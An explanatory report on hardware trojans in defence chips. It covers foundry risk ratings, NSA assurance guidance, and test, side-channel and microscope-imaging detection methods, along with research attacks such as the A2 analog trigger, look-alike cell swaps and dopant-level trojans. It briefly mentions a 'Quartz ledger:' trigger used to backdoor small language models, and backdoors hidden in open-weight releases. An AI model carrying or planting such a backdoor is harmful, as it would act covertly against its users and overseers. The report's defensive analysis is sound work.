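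Getting and using the data was harder. Companies reported it by hand, in different formats, and in such volume that Coleman compares the task to finding small needles in large haystacks. Software suppliers demanded confidentiality agreements before anyone could look at the output of their design tools. Supplier restrictions caused a worse problem for the GPS program. Its contractors were required to hand over complete designs, but licences on design blocks from other firms kept critical pieces out, so government engineers could not fully rebuild and verify the chips. Reviewers were still evaluating the manufacturing data when Coleman reported, and she gives no detection rate for deliberately altered chips.

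The panel wanted to keep both approaches because clearances cannot show that a chip is unaltered, and production data cannot satisfy a rule that only cleared people, or only US citizens and residents, may see a design. Which approach is practical also depends on the factory's age. An old plant with little automation produces little useful data. A leading-edge plant produces plenty, but clearances would be hard to require there because, as officials had told the inspector general's staff, such plants need engineers from all over the world.

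The panel therefore proposed that foundries sell "overlays", extra controls on top of their normal commercial process. One would add independent data checks, another would meet export rules, and a third would protect classified designs. Cost estimates for the third ran from $200 million to $5 billion, and the panel did not find that range credible without further analysis. The panel also criticised the department for developing quantifiable assurance for custom chips and FPGAs but not for off-the-shelf chips, which it buys in the largest numbers.

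### Is fabrication the safest stage?

The panel's most surprising conclusion was that mask-making and wafer fabrication are the least vulnerable steps in producing a modern chip. The Trusted Foundry program had concentrated on exactly those steps. The panel rated the risk of alteration at each stage as follows, taking account of existing safeguards:

| Stage | Likelihood | Consequence | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
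| Design | High | High | High |
| Verification of the design | Medium | High | Medium to high |
| Mask-making | Low | High | Medium to low |
| Wafer fabrication | Low | High | Medium to low |
| Packaging | High | High | High |
| Testing of the finished chip | High | High | High |
| Configuration and programming | High | High | High |

Much of this is plausible, since tampering is generally easier at the design stage than at the foundry. A leading-edge foundry is highly automated, monitors its process closely and guards its customers' designs because its business depends on doing so. The panel thought almost everything else would be easier to attack.

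But the ratings are expert judgements about a narrow range of chips. The panel considered only digital custom chips with FinFETs, the fin-shaped transistors used in advanced processes, and gave the range as below 12 nm. Most of the accredited plants make older kinds of chip, which the panel left for later study, so its ratings are of little use for judging the factories that the Trusted Foundry program protects.

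The panel's make-up is another reason for caution. Its members included employees of Intel, Qualcomm and IBM, and it heard briefings from Intel and GlobalFoundries and another about controls at TSMC. Those companies benefit if the government believes commercial fabrication is safe. But the panel also included the NSA's chief of hardware reverse engineering and a manager from Sandia, and it received classified briefings on threats, so it may have had good evidence that outsiders cannot check.

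The Defense Science Board rated mask-making as very high risk in 2005, which suggests the opposite. Automation may explain part of the difference, but mask-makers still work from the design files. The cell exchange that Dorschel and colleagues devised would not delay the production line. They never tried it at a real foundry, so they did not show that a foundry would miss the change. Coleman does not cite a test in which a foundry caught such a change, either.

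The claim is most convincing when the attacker is an intruder or a single employee at a foundry that wants to make honest chips. It is much weaker if the foundry's owners or the government of its host country take part, because the attacker then controls both the process and the data. The panel's advice on spending is more convincing. It advised against prioritising heightened security for mask-making and fabrication for new funding, and more guards and clearances would do little against a foundry's own management. The department also has far more influence over design, where its own contractors do the work and the panel thought the risk was high.

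### Guidance since the panel

In August 2023, seven months after the law's purchasing rule should have taken effect, the panel found that no standard for chip assurance existed yet. The NSA has provided the most concrete guidance since then, although it refused to co-lead.

NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) defines three levels of assurance for custom chips and FPGAs. A program picks the level based on how much harm the country would suffer if the whole system failed or an adversary subverted it, and on how much the system depends on the chip. Level 1 is for systems whose failure would leave essential defence capabilities intact. Level 3 is for systems whose failure could cause "exceptionally grave harm" or threaten the government's existence, according to the Potomac Officers Club's *NSA Posts Cybersecurity Technical Report on DOD’s Customizable Microelectronics*. The levels indicate how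 much checking a chip needs given what is at stake, not the probability that it is free of trojans, which the panel thinks nobody can calculate.

NSA issued guidance for FPGAs first, publishing the level 3 practices in June 2023, according to the list of reports in its *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*. For fully custom chips, it published a catalogue of threats and the level 1 practices only on August 25, 2026, more than five and a half years after the original deadline. Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development* reports that the catalogue sorts threats into 18 categories, including design requirements, design software and licensed blocks. NSA's list does not yet include custom-chip guidance for levels 2 and 3, which cover the systems where a trojan would do the most damage.

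According to Rambus, which sells chip security technology, the level 1 report still directs programs to use accredited suppliers unless they request a waiver, and recommends extra validation wherever part of the work happens outside accredited companies. This is close to the combination the panel wanted. The panel has had less success in changing the name. The Department of Defense still describes its program for trusted chips as using a "Quantifiable Assurance zero-trust based method."

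The guidance is still limited on advanced packaging, which Intel has also worked on for the department. In October 2020 the department awarded $172.7 million to Intel Federal and Qorvo, another American chip company, for the second phase of a program to develop secure ways of combining separately made chips in one package. The aim was to let the military use commercial technology in small orders and reduce size, weight and power. The panel rated packaging as a high-risk stage, but the RAMP pilot did not test the new method on it. Rambus reports that packages containing several chips also fall outside the main scope of the 2026 guidance.

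## Testing a chip without opening it

Production records come from the foundry, so a buyer who distrusts the foundry would rather measure the chip itself. Most trojans are extra circuits, which take up space, draw current and slightly delay the signals they tap, usually even before they are triggered. Once triggered, they also change something the chip does. A careful enough tester should therefore be able to detect one of these effects without damaging the chip. The Defense Science Board doubted this in 2005, based mainly on one expert's briefing. Researchers have since tried it, often in simulation and sometimes on physical chips.

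### Why rare triggers defeat ordinary tests

Functional testing checks a chip's outputs, as factories do to find defects. A wire stuck at 0 or 1 usually causes errors under many inputs, but a trojan may cause an error under only one.

Suppose a trojan activates when the processor handles one particular 64-bit value. There are 2^64 possible values, or about 1.8 × 10^19. A tester trying a billion a second would need about 585 years to try them all. Testing a thousand chips in parallel would cut this to seven months, but the attacker can require two 64-bit values in a row, which multiplies the time by 2^64. The four-token "Quartz ledger:" trigger that Khilar put into small language models has about a third as many possibilities as a 64-bit value, but a language model answers far fewer than a billion prompts a second.

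Testers who have a chip's design can do better than trying values blindly. A trigger typically combines internal signals that are seldom active, and simulating the design shows which signals those are. In *MERO* (2009), Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues generated tests that target these signals individually. They could not target each possible trojan, because even a circuit of 451 gates allows about 10^9 triggers of up to four signals and about 10^11 different trojans.

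Their program first simulates the clean design on 100,000 random input patterns. It marks a signal as rare if one of its two values appears in at most 20% of those patterns. It then ranks the patterns by how many rare values each produces. Starting with the highest-ranked pattern, it flips each pattern's input bits one at a time and keeps every flip that produces more rare values. It stops when every rare signal has taken its rare value at least N times, where N is usually 1,000.

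If the signals are independent, the expected number of times the tests activate a trigger made of q signals is

S = c × N × p₂ × p₃ × … × p_q

Here each p is the probability that a signal takes its rare value, and c is a constant of at least 1 that depends on the test set. The reasoning is that the first signal takes its rare value at least N times, and the trigger occurs whenever all the others take theirs at the same time. For four signals that are each active 20% of the time, S is at least 8, so the tests will probably activate the trojan. For two signals that are each active once in ten thousand cycles, with c = 1, S is only 0.1. For four such signals, it is one in a billion. The real odds of activating the trojan should be somewhat better, because the program favors patterns that produce several rare values together, but an attacker can still choose a trigger that the tests will probably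 miss.

Chakraborty and colleagues compared their patterns with standard defect tests and with the 100,000 random patterns on eight circuits. On average, the tests detected these shares of randomly chosen trojans:

| Test patterns | Two-signal triggers | Four-signal triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard defect tests | 58% | 13% |
| Random patterns | 88% | 72% |
| MERO | 94% | 83% |

The poor result for standard tests confirms that a chip can pass the factory test with a trojan inside. MERO also needed about 85% fewer patterns than random testing, though it found fewer four-signal trojans on three of the eight circuits. The MERO patterns activated 93.5% of the four-signal trojans but exposed only 83%, because the effect of some activated trojans never reached an output that the tester could see.

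All of these results come from simulations of public benchmark circuits with about 1,000 to 6,500 internal signals, far fewer than a modern processor has. The 20% threshold also makes the sampled triggers much easier to activate than the ones a careful attacker would choose. MERO detected an average of 88% of trojans that count a rare event up to 32 times, but a time bomb can count far higher.

### Fingerprints from power and timing

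A tester can also look for a trojan without activating it, by measuring the chip's side channels. These are physical quantities, such as power use, timing and electromagnetic emission, that reveal what the chip is doing. Codebreakers had long used side channels to extract secret keys from chips. *Trojan Detection Using IC Fingerprinting* (Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues, 2007) applied the same measurements to finding trojans.

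The procedure starts with a few chips from a batch. The tester runs the same inputs through each one and records its power use or another side channel, then takes these chips apart, destroying them, to confirm that they match the design. If they match, their recordings become the fingerprint of a clean chip, including the normal differences among clean chips. The tester runs the same inputs through the remaining chips, which stay intact, and flags any whose recording falls outside the normal range.

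The difficulty is that clean chips aren't identical. A simple model of the power recorded at time t is

m(t) = s(t) + v(t) + n(t) + h(t)

where s is the power that the design should draw on those inputs, v is the deviation of this particular chip from the average, n is measurement noise, and h is the trojan's contribution, which is zero in a clean chip. Noise changes from one recording to the next, so averaging 100 recordings reduces it about tenfold. Averaging does nothing about v. Slight differences in manufacturing make one chip's transistors leakier or slower than another's, and they stay that way. The tester can learn the usual range of v only by measuring several clean chips.

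The power a trojan adds, h, is often much smaller than the normal variation between chips, v, so comparing total power is useless. But v tends to follow certain patterns. For example, a slightly leaky chip draws more power throughout the recording. Agrawal and colleagues used a statistical method to separate the patterns in which clean chips vary a lot from those in which they hardly vary. A small trojan can stand out in the second group because there is little variation to hide it.

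With this method, Agrawal and colleagues detected trojans three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the main circuit, down to about 0.01% of its size. They used power simulations with simulated manufacturing variation, not fabricated chips, and called the results preliminary. They expected that finding even smaller trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require engineers to design the chips differently. Because the limit is a percentage, larger trojans can go undetected in larger chips. In a chip with 100 million transistors, 0.01% is 10,000 transistors, enough for an elaborate trojan.

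Unlike side-channel measurements, functional tests can expose a three-gate trojan as easily as a larger one if the tester can activate it, and manufacturing variation does not obscure a wrong output. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore recommended using both methods, and considered side channels more effective for trojans above about 0.1% of the chip's area. They also suggested running MERO's patterns during power measurements, because a partly activated trojan draws more current than a dormant one. In *MERS*, Huang, Bhunia and Mishra later developed a test generator specifically for side-channel detection.

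The fingerprinting method depends on clean sample chips. Ashok, Turner and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* that a foundry could prepare a second set of masks and alter only some of the chips. If it alters one chip in twenty and the buyer takes ten apart, there is a 60% chance that all ten are clean. A buyer relying on destructive inspection alone would then accept the whole batch, but one who had also taken fingerprints would have ten good references, and the altered chips might stand out against them.

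If the foundry alters every chip, there are no outliers. The buyer can then find the trojan only by taking the sample apart and noticing the change. If the buyer misses it, the trojan becomes part of the "clean" fingerprint. Open-weight models present the same problem because every download of a given release is the same file, so comparing copies cannot reveal a backdoor that the publisher put there.

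### How DARPA defined success

Claims about detection are hard to compare unless researchers agree on what counts as a success. DARPA tried to settle this in its TRUST in Integrated Circuits program, which aimed to make chips trustworthy even when untrusted companies had designed and manufactured them. *Metrics for TRUST in Integrated Circuits* (Wilt, Meitzler and DeVale, 2008) explains the scoring. All three worked at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which developed the metrics.

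A method's score has two parts: the probability that it detects a change someone made, and the probability that it raises a false alarm where there is none. Neither means much alone, since a tester who rejects every chip detects every trojan. Making a test more sensitive usually raises both probabilities, so Wilt and colleagues compare methods by the whole curve relating the two.

The program also changed what testers had to look for, which DARPA's *TRUST* page describes as any change to the chip, harmful or not. Testers therefore don't have to guess what an attacker wants. But foundries also make harmless changes, such as adding bits of metal to keep the layers even during polishing, and a useful method has to ignore those.

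The first-phase targets applied to individual transistors and wires. A team had 480 hours of human and machine time to test a chip of 100,000 transistors. It had to detect 90% of the elements that an untrusted foundry had changed and flag no more than one in a thousand unchanged elements. For changes made during the design of a custom chip, the detection target was 80%. Later phases required higher detection rates and fewer false alarms, on larger chips and in less time.

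A false-alarm rate of one in a thousand allows about 100 false alarms on a clean chip of that size, and somebody has to investigate each one. Wilt and colleagues calculate that even a team with no false alarms could prove it meets that rate on a single test chip only if its method could narrow a change down to fewer than 43 transistors. A power fingerprint of the whole chip produces only one result per chip, so by the same arithmetic, about 2,300 clean chips would have to pass without a false alarm to establish the rate with 90% confidence.

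How much false alarms matter to a buyer depends on what the buyer does with the flagged chips. Suppose a test detects 90% of altered chips and wrongly flags one clean chip in a thousand. In an order of 100,000 chips with ten altered ones, it would flag nine of the ten and about 100 clean chips. The buyer could afford to throw away every flagged chip, but one altered chip would remain in the batch. Anyone accusing the foundry would have to explain why more than nine out of ten flagged chips were clean.

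These metrics avoid the Air Force panel's objection to quantifiable assurance because they don't depend on how often adversaries attempt sabotage. Wilt and colleagues assumed that an adversary could alter the chip and asked only how likely a tester was to notice. Researchers can measure that likelihood by altering test chips themselves. But the results apply only to the kinds of alteration they try, and a foundry's good record gives no assurance, because an adversary may leave many designs alone before changing one.

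The program's targets are much better documented publicly than its results. Wilt and colleagues wrote about the first phase and give no scores, and DARPA's page doesn't list the teams' detection rates. The program is therefore a good model for judging a method, but not evidence that any method met the standard.

### A trojan smaller than the noise

*A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes a trojan designed to defeat both functional tests and fingerprints. In earlier trojans, a rarer trigger generally needed more gates, which were easier to measure. The researchers avoided this trade-off with an analog trigger, which responds to a gradually changing voltage instead of counting in 0s and 1s.

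The trigger contains a tiny capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. Each time a chosen wire switches, the capacitor gains a little charge, which slowly leaks away. Ordinary programs switch that wire so seldom that the capacitor stays almost empty. A program written to set off the trigger can switch the wire rapidly, so the charge builds up until it activates the payload, which gives the program full privileges. The capacitor does the job of a digital counter, but the analog trigger takes up only about as much room as one or two cells, while a digital version that Yang and colleagues made for comparison needed 91.

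The researchers had a small open-source processor manufactured with the trojan inside, on a 65 nm process, because no existing simulator could handle both the analog trigger and the whole digital processor. The attack worked on all ten chips they tested, at six temperatures from −25 °C to 100 °C. None of the five ordinary benchmark programs they ran triggered the trojan at any of those temperatures.

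The trigger measures 6.4 by 2 micrometres and takes up about 0.0006% of the 2.1-square-millimetre chip, a much smaller share than the smallest trojans in Agrawal's simulations. It delays the wire it taps by about a picosecond, while the processor's clock cycle lasts roughly 4,000 picoseconds. In simulations, it uses at most half a microwatt, and far less when nobody is attacking. The processor's power use varies between 17 and 24 milliwatts while running the benchmarks, and Yang and colleagues emphasise that this variation is thousands of times larger than the trojan's power use.

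That comparison makes the trojan look a little harder to detect than it is, because a fingerprinting tester runs the same program on every chip and so removes most of the variation between programs. The measured variation within each program is a fairer benchmark. It was up to 3 microwatts either way, the trojan's maximum is only a sixth of that, and differences between chips would add more variation. Yang and colleagues argued from such figures that existing defences would fail, but they didn't test those defences on their chips. The team also knew the design of the processor they attacked. A foundry would first have to work out from the layout which wires to use, which Yang and colleagues considered harder but feasible.

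Their own suggestion was to stop relying on tests before use and monitor the chip while it runs. Hou, He and colleagues (2018), in *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness*, built such a monitor. It counts how often selected wires switch within a short window of time and interrupts the processor when the count reaches a threshold A. If a trojan needs n switches to activate, the probability of catching it is

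- 0 if n is no greater than A
- n/A − 1 if n is between A and 2A
- 1 if n is at least 2A

With a threshold of 10, the monitor always catches a trojan that needs 20 switches, catches one that needs 15 half the time, and never catches one that needs 10. It can miss the one that needs 15 because the switching may be split between two windows, so that neither count reaches the threshold. The triggers on Yang's chips needed between about 7 and 14 switches on average. Catching the fastest every time would require a threshold of 3, which is practical only for wires that rarely switch in normal use. Hou and colleagues can accept some false alarms because the processor only pauses, checks whether its privilege settings have changed, and continues.

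They demonstrated the monitor on a fabricated 130 nm chip that contained a trojan based on A2. But it checks only the wires its designers selected and detects only one kind of trigger. The designers also have to include it before fabrication, so the foundry manufactures the monitor too. *SPICED* (2024) describes a way to search for similar analog trojans in the circuit description before it goes to the foundry. That may catch a trojan added by a dishonest designer, but not one the foundry adds later.

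### Recent work without clean chips

Much of the later research tries to do without clean sample chips. Ashok and colleagues placed a thin diamond on the silicon. Defects in the diamond glow differently depending on the magnetic field, so a camera can map the currents in the chip underneath. A neural network compressed the images, and a clustering program sorted them into groups without knowing which came from altered circuits. If a batch contains both clean and altered chips, their images should form separate groups, and the buyer would only need to identify which group is clean.

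Ashok and colleagues detected trojans whose trigger was as small as 0.5% of the total logic. That is about fifty times larger than the smallest trojans in Agrawal's simulations, but the figure is more realistic because it comes from physical measurements. However, they used FPGAs as stand-ins for custom chips, removed the packaging to bring the diamond closer, and excluded analog trojans such as A2.

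Tahghigh and Salmani (2026), in *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, detect trojans from a chip's electromagnetic emissions, without needing clean chips or examples of known trojans. Their method looks for two distinct kinds of emission in the recordings by checking whether two clusters explain the data better than one, after a penalty for the extra complexity, and how far apart the clusters are relative to their spread. In tests on AES-128 encryption designs with four different trojans, the trojan-free and activated conditions separated clearly.

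This method can find a trojan only if its trigger occurs while the tester is recording. Otherwise there is no second kind of emission to find, and the tester is back to searching for a rare trigger. The method also fails if the trojan is always on, because there is no period of normal behavior for comparison. Two companion papers from early 2026, *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection* and *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection*, address the always-on case.

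Other researchers want methods that buyers could use on large numbers of chips from any vendor. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) argues for combining power and emission measurements with tests designed to set off rare triggers, working from outside the chip and without the designer's help. Hasan and colleagues pursue a related idea for off-the-shelf processors.

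Good results on small test circuits may not carry over to real products. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025), in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, note that industrial chips often have hundreds of thousands to millions of internal connections, while the public benchmarks are much smaller and made by hand. They wrote software that inserts trojan-like patterns into industrial-size designs, and leading machine-learning detectors failed to find them. Those detectors read design files, so their failure isn't direct evidence against side-channel methods, which measure a chip's power use or emissions. But there is reason to expect side-channel methods to do worse on large chips too, since a trojan of a given size contributes a smaller share of the total signal.

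## Comparing the finished chip with its design

A buyer who holds the layout can look for the trojan itself by taking a finished chip apart, photographing its circuits and checking each cell against the layout. Power and timing measurements, by contrast, have to separate a trojan's small effect from the normal differences between chips. Inspection works however rare the trigger is, because a dormant cell is as visible as an active one. The buyer doesn't have to guess what an attacker wanted, and can use the layout as the reference instead of a clean sample chip.

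For a buyer who designed the chip, this is the most direct check there is, because an image shows what the foundry actually built.

### From package to picture

*SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering and described how laboratories recover an unknown circuit. They usually dissolve the plastic package with acid. They often cut through one sample to learn the material and thickness of each layer. They then strip another sample layer by layer, by etching, polishing or bombarding it with ions, and photograph each layer with a scanning electron microscope. This instrument sweeps a beam of electrons across the surface and builds an image from the electrons that come back. Technicians must keep the surface flat and stop at the right depth, or they destroy part of the next layer.

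Each image covers only a small tile. Software stitches the overlapping tiles together, stacks the layers, identifies the wires and cells, and traces the connections between them. Al Hasan, Mostafiz and colleagues warn in *EVHA* (2022) that a complete reconstruction is very expensive, uses up many samples and can take months.

A buyer who has the layout can take a shortcut, because checking a known circuit is easier than working out an unknown one. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues photographed only the lowest layer, which contains the cells. They reached it from underneath, so they didn't have to remove the wiring. They ground away most of the silicon base with a computer-controlled mill, dissolved the rest with choline hydroxide, and photographed the exposed underside with the microscope.

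The researchers then had to align the images with the layout. Images taken from the back of the chip are mirror images, and stitching errors had made the composite slightly trapezoidal, so the software had to correct the perspective as well as the scale and rotation. It could then cut out a small picture of each cell and label it with the type specified in the layout.

The matching relied on vias, the metal plugs that connect a cell to the wiring above it and appear as bright dots. Where the layout specified a filler cell, a blank that closes a gap between logic cells, the program searched for vias, which would mean that somebody had put a working cell there. Where the layout specified a logic cell, the program compared its image with that of another cell of the same type on the same chip and flagged it if the two differed. For cell types that look much alike, it compared only the pattern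 of vias.

### Forty changes in four chips

Puschner and colleagues presented their test in 2023. They used four chips, made on 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes, that Thorben Moos had designed for his doctoral research. Nobody could add a trojan to a finished chip, so Moos altered the design files. He made ten changes at random positions in each file, so that each chip seemed to have four extra logic cells and six cells of the wrong type. His colleagues then searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were, much as researchers do in blind audits of AI models.

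Altering the files is a fair test of the comparison, because the mismatch looks the same whether someone has changed the chip or the files. It doesn't show whether a foundry could make such changes unnoticed or whether the resulting trojan would work.

| Process | Cells | Extra cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
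| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. Ruhr University Bochum's press release, *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, reports 500 false alarms among "more than 1.5 million" cells, but the team's own counts add up to 517 among 3.4 million. The release doesn't explain the difference. On either count, the method wrongly flagged no more than about one cell in 3,000, which left a few hundred small pictures that a person can check by eye.

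These results compare well with the first-phase targets of DARPA's TRUST program, although the 70% detection rate on the 28 nm chip fell short of DARPA's 90%. Puschner and colleagues needed about 40 hours of imaging and computing for that chip, which has nearly 1.5 million cells, while DARPA allowed 480 hours for a much smaller one. The comparison is rough because DARPA counted transistors and wires rather than cells, and the 40 hours exclude preparing the sample and reviewing the false alarms.

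The method found every change in the three older chips, but there were only 30. A method that misses nearly one such change in ten would still have a 5% chance of finding all 30.

Debris or dust affected 161 cells and caused false alarms. On the 28 nm chip, a single speck or hair can cover a whole row of cells. Nobody can check the covered cells on that sample, which is one reason Karadağ and colleagues say perfect results require several samples of the same chip. Puschner and colleagues hoped that a cleaner room, a better microscope and better software would reveal the changes they had missed.

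### Cells that look the same

Dorschel and colleagues went back to the same images to find out whether poor pictures or the cells themselves had caused the misses. They took 50 examples of each cell type, aligned them and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them. This removed most of the noise and left a clean map of each type's vias. To compare two types, they laid one map over the other and calculated

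similarity = m / (m + u)

where m is the number of via positions the two types share and u is the number that only one of them has. For example, two versions of an OR gate share 12 positions and differ in 4, so their similarity is 12/16, or 0.75. A score of 1 means that the maps are identical. Dorschel and colleagues scored only pairs of equal width, because a wider or narrower cell wouldn't fit, and only pairs with different functions, because exchanging two cells that do the same thing is harmless.

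Most pairs were easy to tell apart. The average similarity was between 0.35 and 0.37 on the three older processes, but 0.5 at 28 nm, where five pairs scored exactly 1. Four of these paired an inverter with a buffer, and the fifth paired an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, with an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when they are the same. The 90 nm and 40 nm chips each had one identical pair, and the 65 nm chip had none. The nine cell types in the five 28 nm pairs account for about 9,600 cells, which is less than 1% of that chip's total but still gives an attacker many cells to choose from.

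A sharper image of the same kind would not help with these pairs, because the vias are in the same places. However, Dorschel and colleagues used a better matching rule on the old images and found all three changes that the first team had missed. The rule flags a cell only if some other type fits it clearly better than the type on its label. A speck of dirt rarely triggers the rule, because it makes the cell fit every type worse.

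The new method detected all 24 replaced cells in the original test. It also cut false alarms from 343 to 91 at 28 nm and from 136 to 30 at 90 nm, but they rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nm. At 65 nm, they rose from 6 to more than 5,000 because the software misidentified bright flaws in the images as vias. Dorschel and colleagues therefore recommend using the old and new methods together.

Software improvements can thus deal with random changes, but a competent attacker would pick cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues chose such cells for the trojans they designed for the Ibex processor. The 28 nm version has two swaps between inverters and buffers, and the 65 nm version has three between XOR and XNOR gates. The team could judge how each version would look without manufacturing it, because the image collection already contained nearly all the cells they used.

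They call both trojans visually undetectable. The evidence is strong at 28 nm and weaker at 65 nm, where no two types are identical. Among the ten most similar pairs at 65 nm, their method missed about half of the exchanges for the two hardest pairs and about a fifth or fewer for the other eight. If each of the three exchanges independently had an even chance of escaping detection, the method would flag at least one of them seven times out of eight, but someone would still have to recognise it among thousands of false alarms.

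The remedy is for designers to tell their layout software not to use the nine look-alike types. When Dorschel and colleagues did this for the 28 nm processor, its area grew by only 0.013%, its power use by 0.022% and its signal delays by 0.047%. The foundry could still insert one of the banned cells, but the design would no longer contain a look-alike for it to replace, so the swap would be visible in the images. Finding the look-alikes takes about a day of computing on a laptop and a few hours of manual review, and has to be done only once for each cell library. Dorschel and colleagues also want the makers of cell libraries to ensure that no two types share a via pattern.

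This remedy requires control of the design before fabrication, so it can't help the buyer of an off-the-shelf chip. It also protects only against exchanged cells. Dorschel and colleagues write of the general case, "If the attacker model is essentially unrestricted, no practical defenses are feasible."

### Changes in the doping

A foundry that controls the whole process can alter a transistor without moving or replacing anything. Transistors work because the foundry adds traces of other elements, called dopants, to the silicon. One kind produces n-type silicon, in which negative charges carry the current, and another produces p-type silicon, in which positive charges do. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013) showed in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* how to build a trojan by putting the wrong dopant in chosen places.

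The simplest example is an inverter altered to always output 1. A normal inverter has one transistor that can connect the output to the supply voltage and another that can connect it to ground. Changing the dopant in the first transistor permanently connects the output to the supply, and changing it in part of the second cuts the connection to ground. The wiring, the transistor gates and the outlines of the active silicon are unchanged, so an ordinary image of the chip still matches the layout.

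Becker and colleagues applied this to the design of the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Programs use the generator to create secret keys. Its last stage scrambles two random 128-bit values to produce the output. The trojan fixes all of the first value and 96 bits of the second, which leaves 32 random bits. The output still passes NIST's statistical tests for randomness, but an attacker who knows the fixed bits has only about 4.3 billion (2^32) possibilities to try, which takes less than five seconds at a billion a second. The generator also has a built-in self-test, which feeds in a fixed input and compares a checksum of the result with a stored one. The trojan passes if the attacker chooses fixed bits that give the correct checksum.

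A second example leaves the logic unchanged. Becker and colleagues altered the doping in two gates of an encryption circuit that was protected against power measurements. For some inputs, the altered gates consume nearly twice as much energy as before, which reveals the secret key to someone who knows what to measure. Functional tests can't find this trojan because the circuit never gives a wrong answer.

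Becker and colleagues assumed that inspectors could hardly ever see such changes. A year later, *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that an electron microscope can reveal them. The microscope's beam knocks electrons out of the surface and leaves it positively charged. A contact on a large conducting region draws replacement electrons from it, loses its charge and looks bright. A contact on a small region stays charged, pulls back some of the escaping electrons and looks dark. Doping affects the brightness because it determines the size of the conducting region.

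Sugawara and colleagues tried this on a 180 nm chip with cells that differed only in their doping. Some designers use such cells to hide circuits from competitors. All four combinations of dopant and surrounding silicon looked different. But the team had to expose the layer of contacts just above the transistors and magnify it four times as much as a wiring layer, which can require 16 times as many images. They estimated that a small encryption circuit on that process would need 77 images at the lower magnification, so the full check could take more than 1,200.

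Dopant trojans can therefore be seen, contrary to what Becker and colleagues believed, but finding them costs much more than finding an exchanged cell. Dorschel and colleagues left doping out of their study because they expected that taking consistently good images of it across a whole chip would be expensive and difficult. A buyer who can't afford such imaging has to accept that a dishonest foundry could hide a trojan in the doping.

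### The newest chips

Inspection is also least proven on the chips that the US Defense Department most wants from commercial foundries. Most of the chip-imaging papers surveyed by Karadağ and colleagues studied chips made on processes from 180 nm to 28 nm, which the industry introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four covered chips with FinFETs, which arrived around 2012, and none covered the generation after FinFETs. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly verify chips made on current processes.

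That may be too pessimistic about governments. The equipment costs millions of dollars, and the survey finds that its practical use is mostly in national security, where the best results may be secret. But the survey also gives reason to doubt some of the published results. Karadağ and colleagues examined all 30 sets of tools or data released with the 187 papers, and could reproduce the main results with only seven.

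Speed is another difficulty. Al Hasan and colleagues set a goal of scanning a 22 nm chip of 4 by 4 millimetres in less than a day. Puschner and colleagues took 36 hours to image just under one square millimetre at 28 nm, and at that pace the larger chip would take 25 days. Al Hasan and colleagues propose scanning the chip quickly at low resolution first, then rescanning only the places that need a closer look. They also propose filling unused space on the chip with one example of every cell type. An electrical test would confirm that each example computes the right function, and its image would then serve as the reference for all other cells of that type.

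### How many chips to destroy

Even a perfect inspection applies only to the chip on the microscope, which nobody can use afterwards. If the foundry altered every chip in an order, inspecting one is enough. But a foundry that expects inspection may alter only some of them, as Ashok and colleagues warn. If a fraction f of a large order contains the trojan, and the buyer inspects n chips chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is

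P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose the foundry altered 1% of the chips. The probability of catching the trojan by inspecting ten of them is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. To reach 95%, the buyer has to inspect, and therefore destroy, 299 chips. At 36 hours each, the imaging alone would take one microscope almost 15 months. If inspection detects the trojan in only half of the altered chips, the number of chips the buyer has to destroy rises to 598.

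Small military orders require slightly fewer inspections, but the inspections destroy a larger share of the chips. In an order of 1,000 with ten altered chips, the buyer would have to destroy 258 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If the inspectors found nothing, the buyer would still not know that the other 742 were clean.

An attacker who alters only part of an order needs a second set of masks, which is expensive and leaves more evidence for an auditor to find. Power fingerprinting of the remaining chips can also help, but a few exchanged cells may be too small a change to show up in the measurements.

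X-rays could in principle remove the need to destroy any chips. In ptychographic tomography, a beam scans the chip from many angles and a computer reconstructs a three-dimensional image from how the X-rays scatter. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging with minimal data acquisition* (2022) cites an earlier experiment that imaged a 22 nm chip at a resolution of 14.6 nm. In *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025), Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues report reaching 4 nm by replacing each long exposure with a burst of short ones, which let them correct for instabilities in the beam.

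The X-rays came from a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator, and one image took 40 hours, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024). The team imaged about 14,000 points a second, which in 40 hours covers a cube roughly 5 micrometres across. One square millimetre of chip contains 40,000 squares of that width. Physics Today reported that an upgrade to the synchrotron could in theory cut the 40 hours to one, but scanning a square millimetre would still take more than four years.

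Aidukas and colleagues accept that X-ray methods are too slow for inspecting chips on a large scale. They are trying to speed up the methods by using the regular, layered structure of chips, which would also reduce the X-ray dose. The dose matters because radiation can damage a chip the buyer still intends to use.

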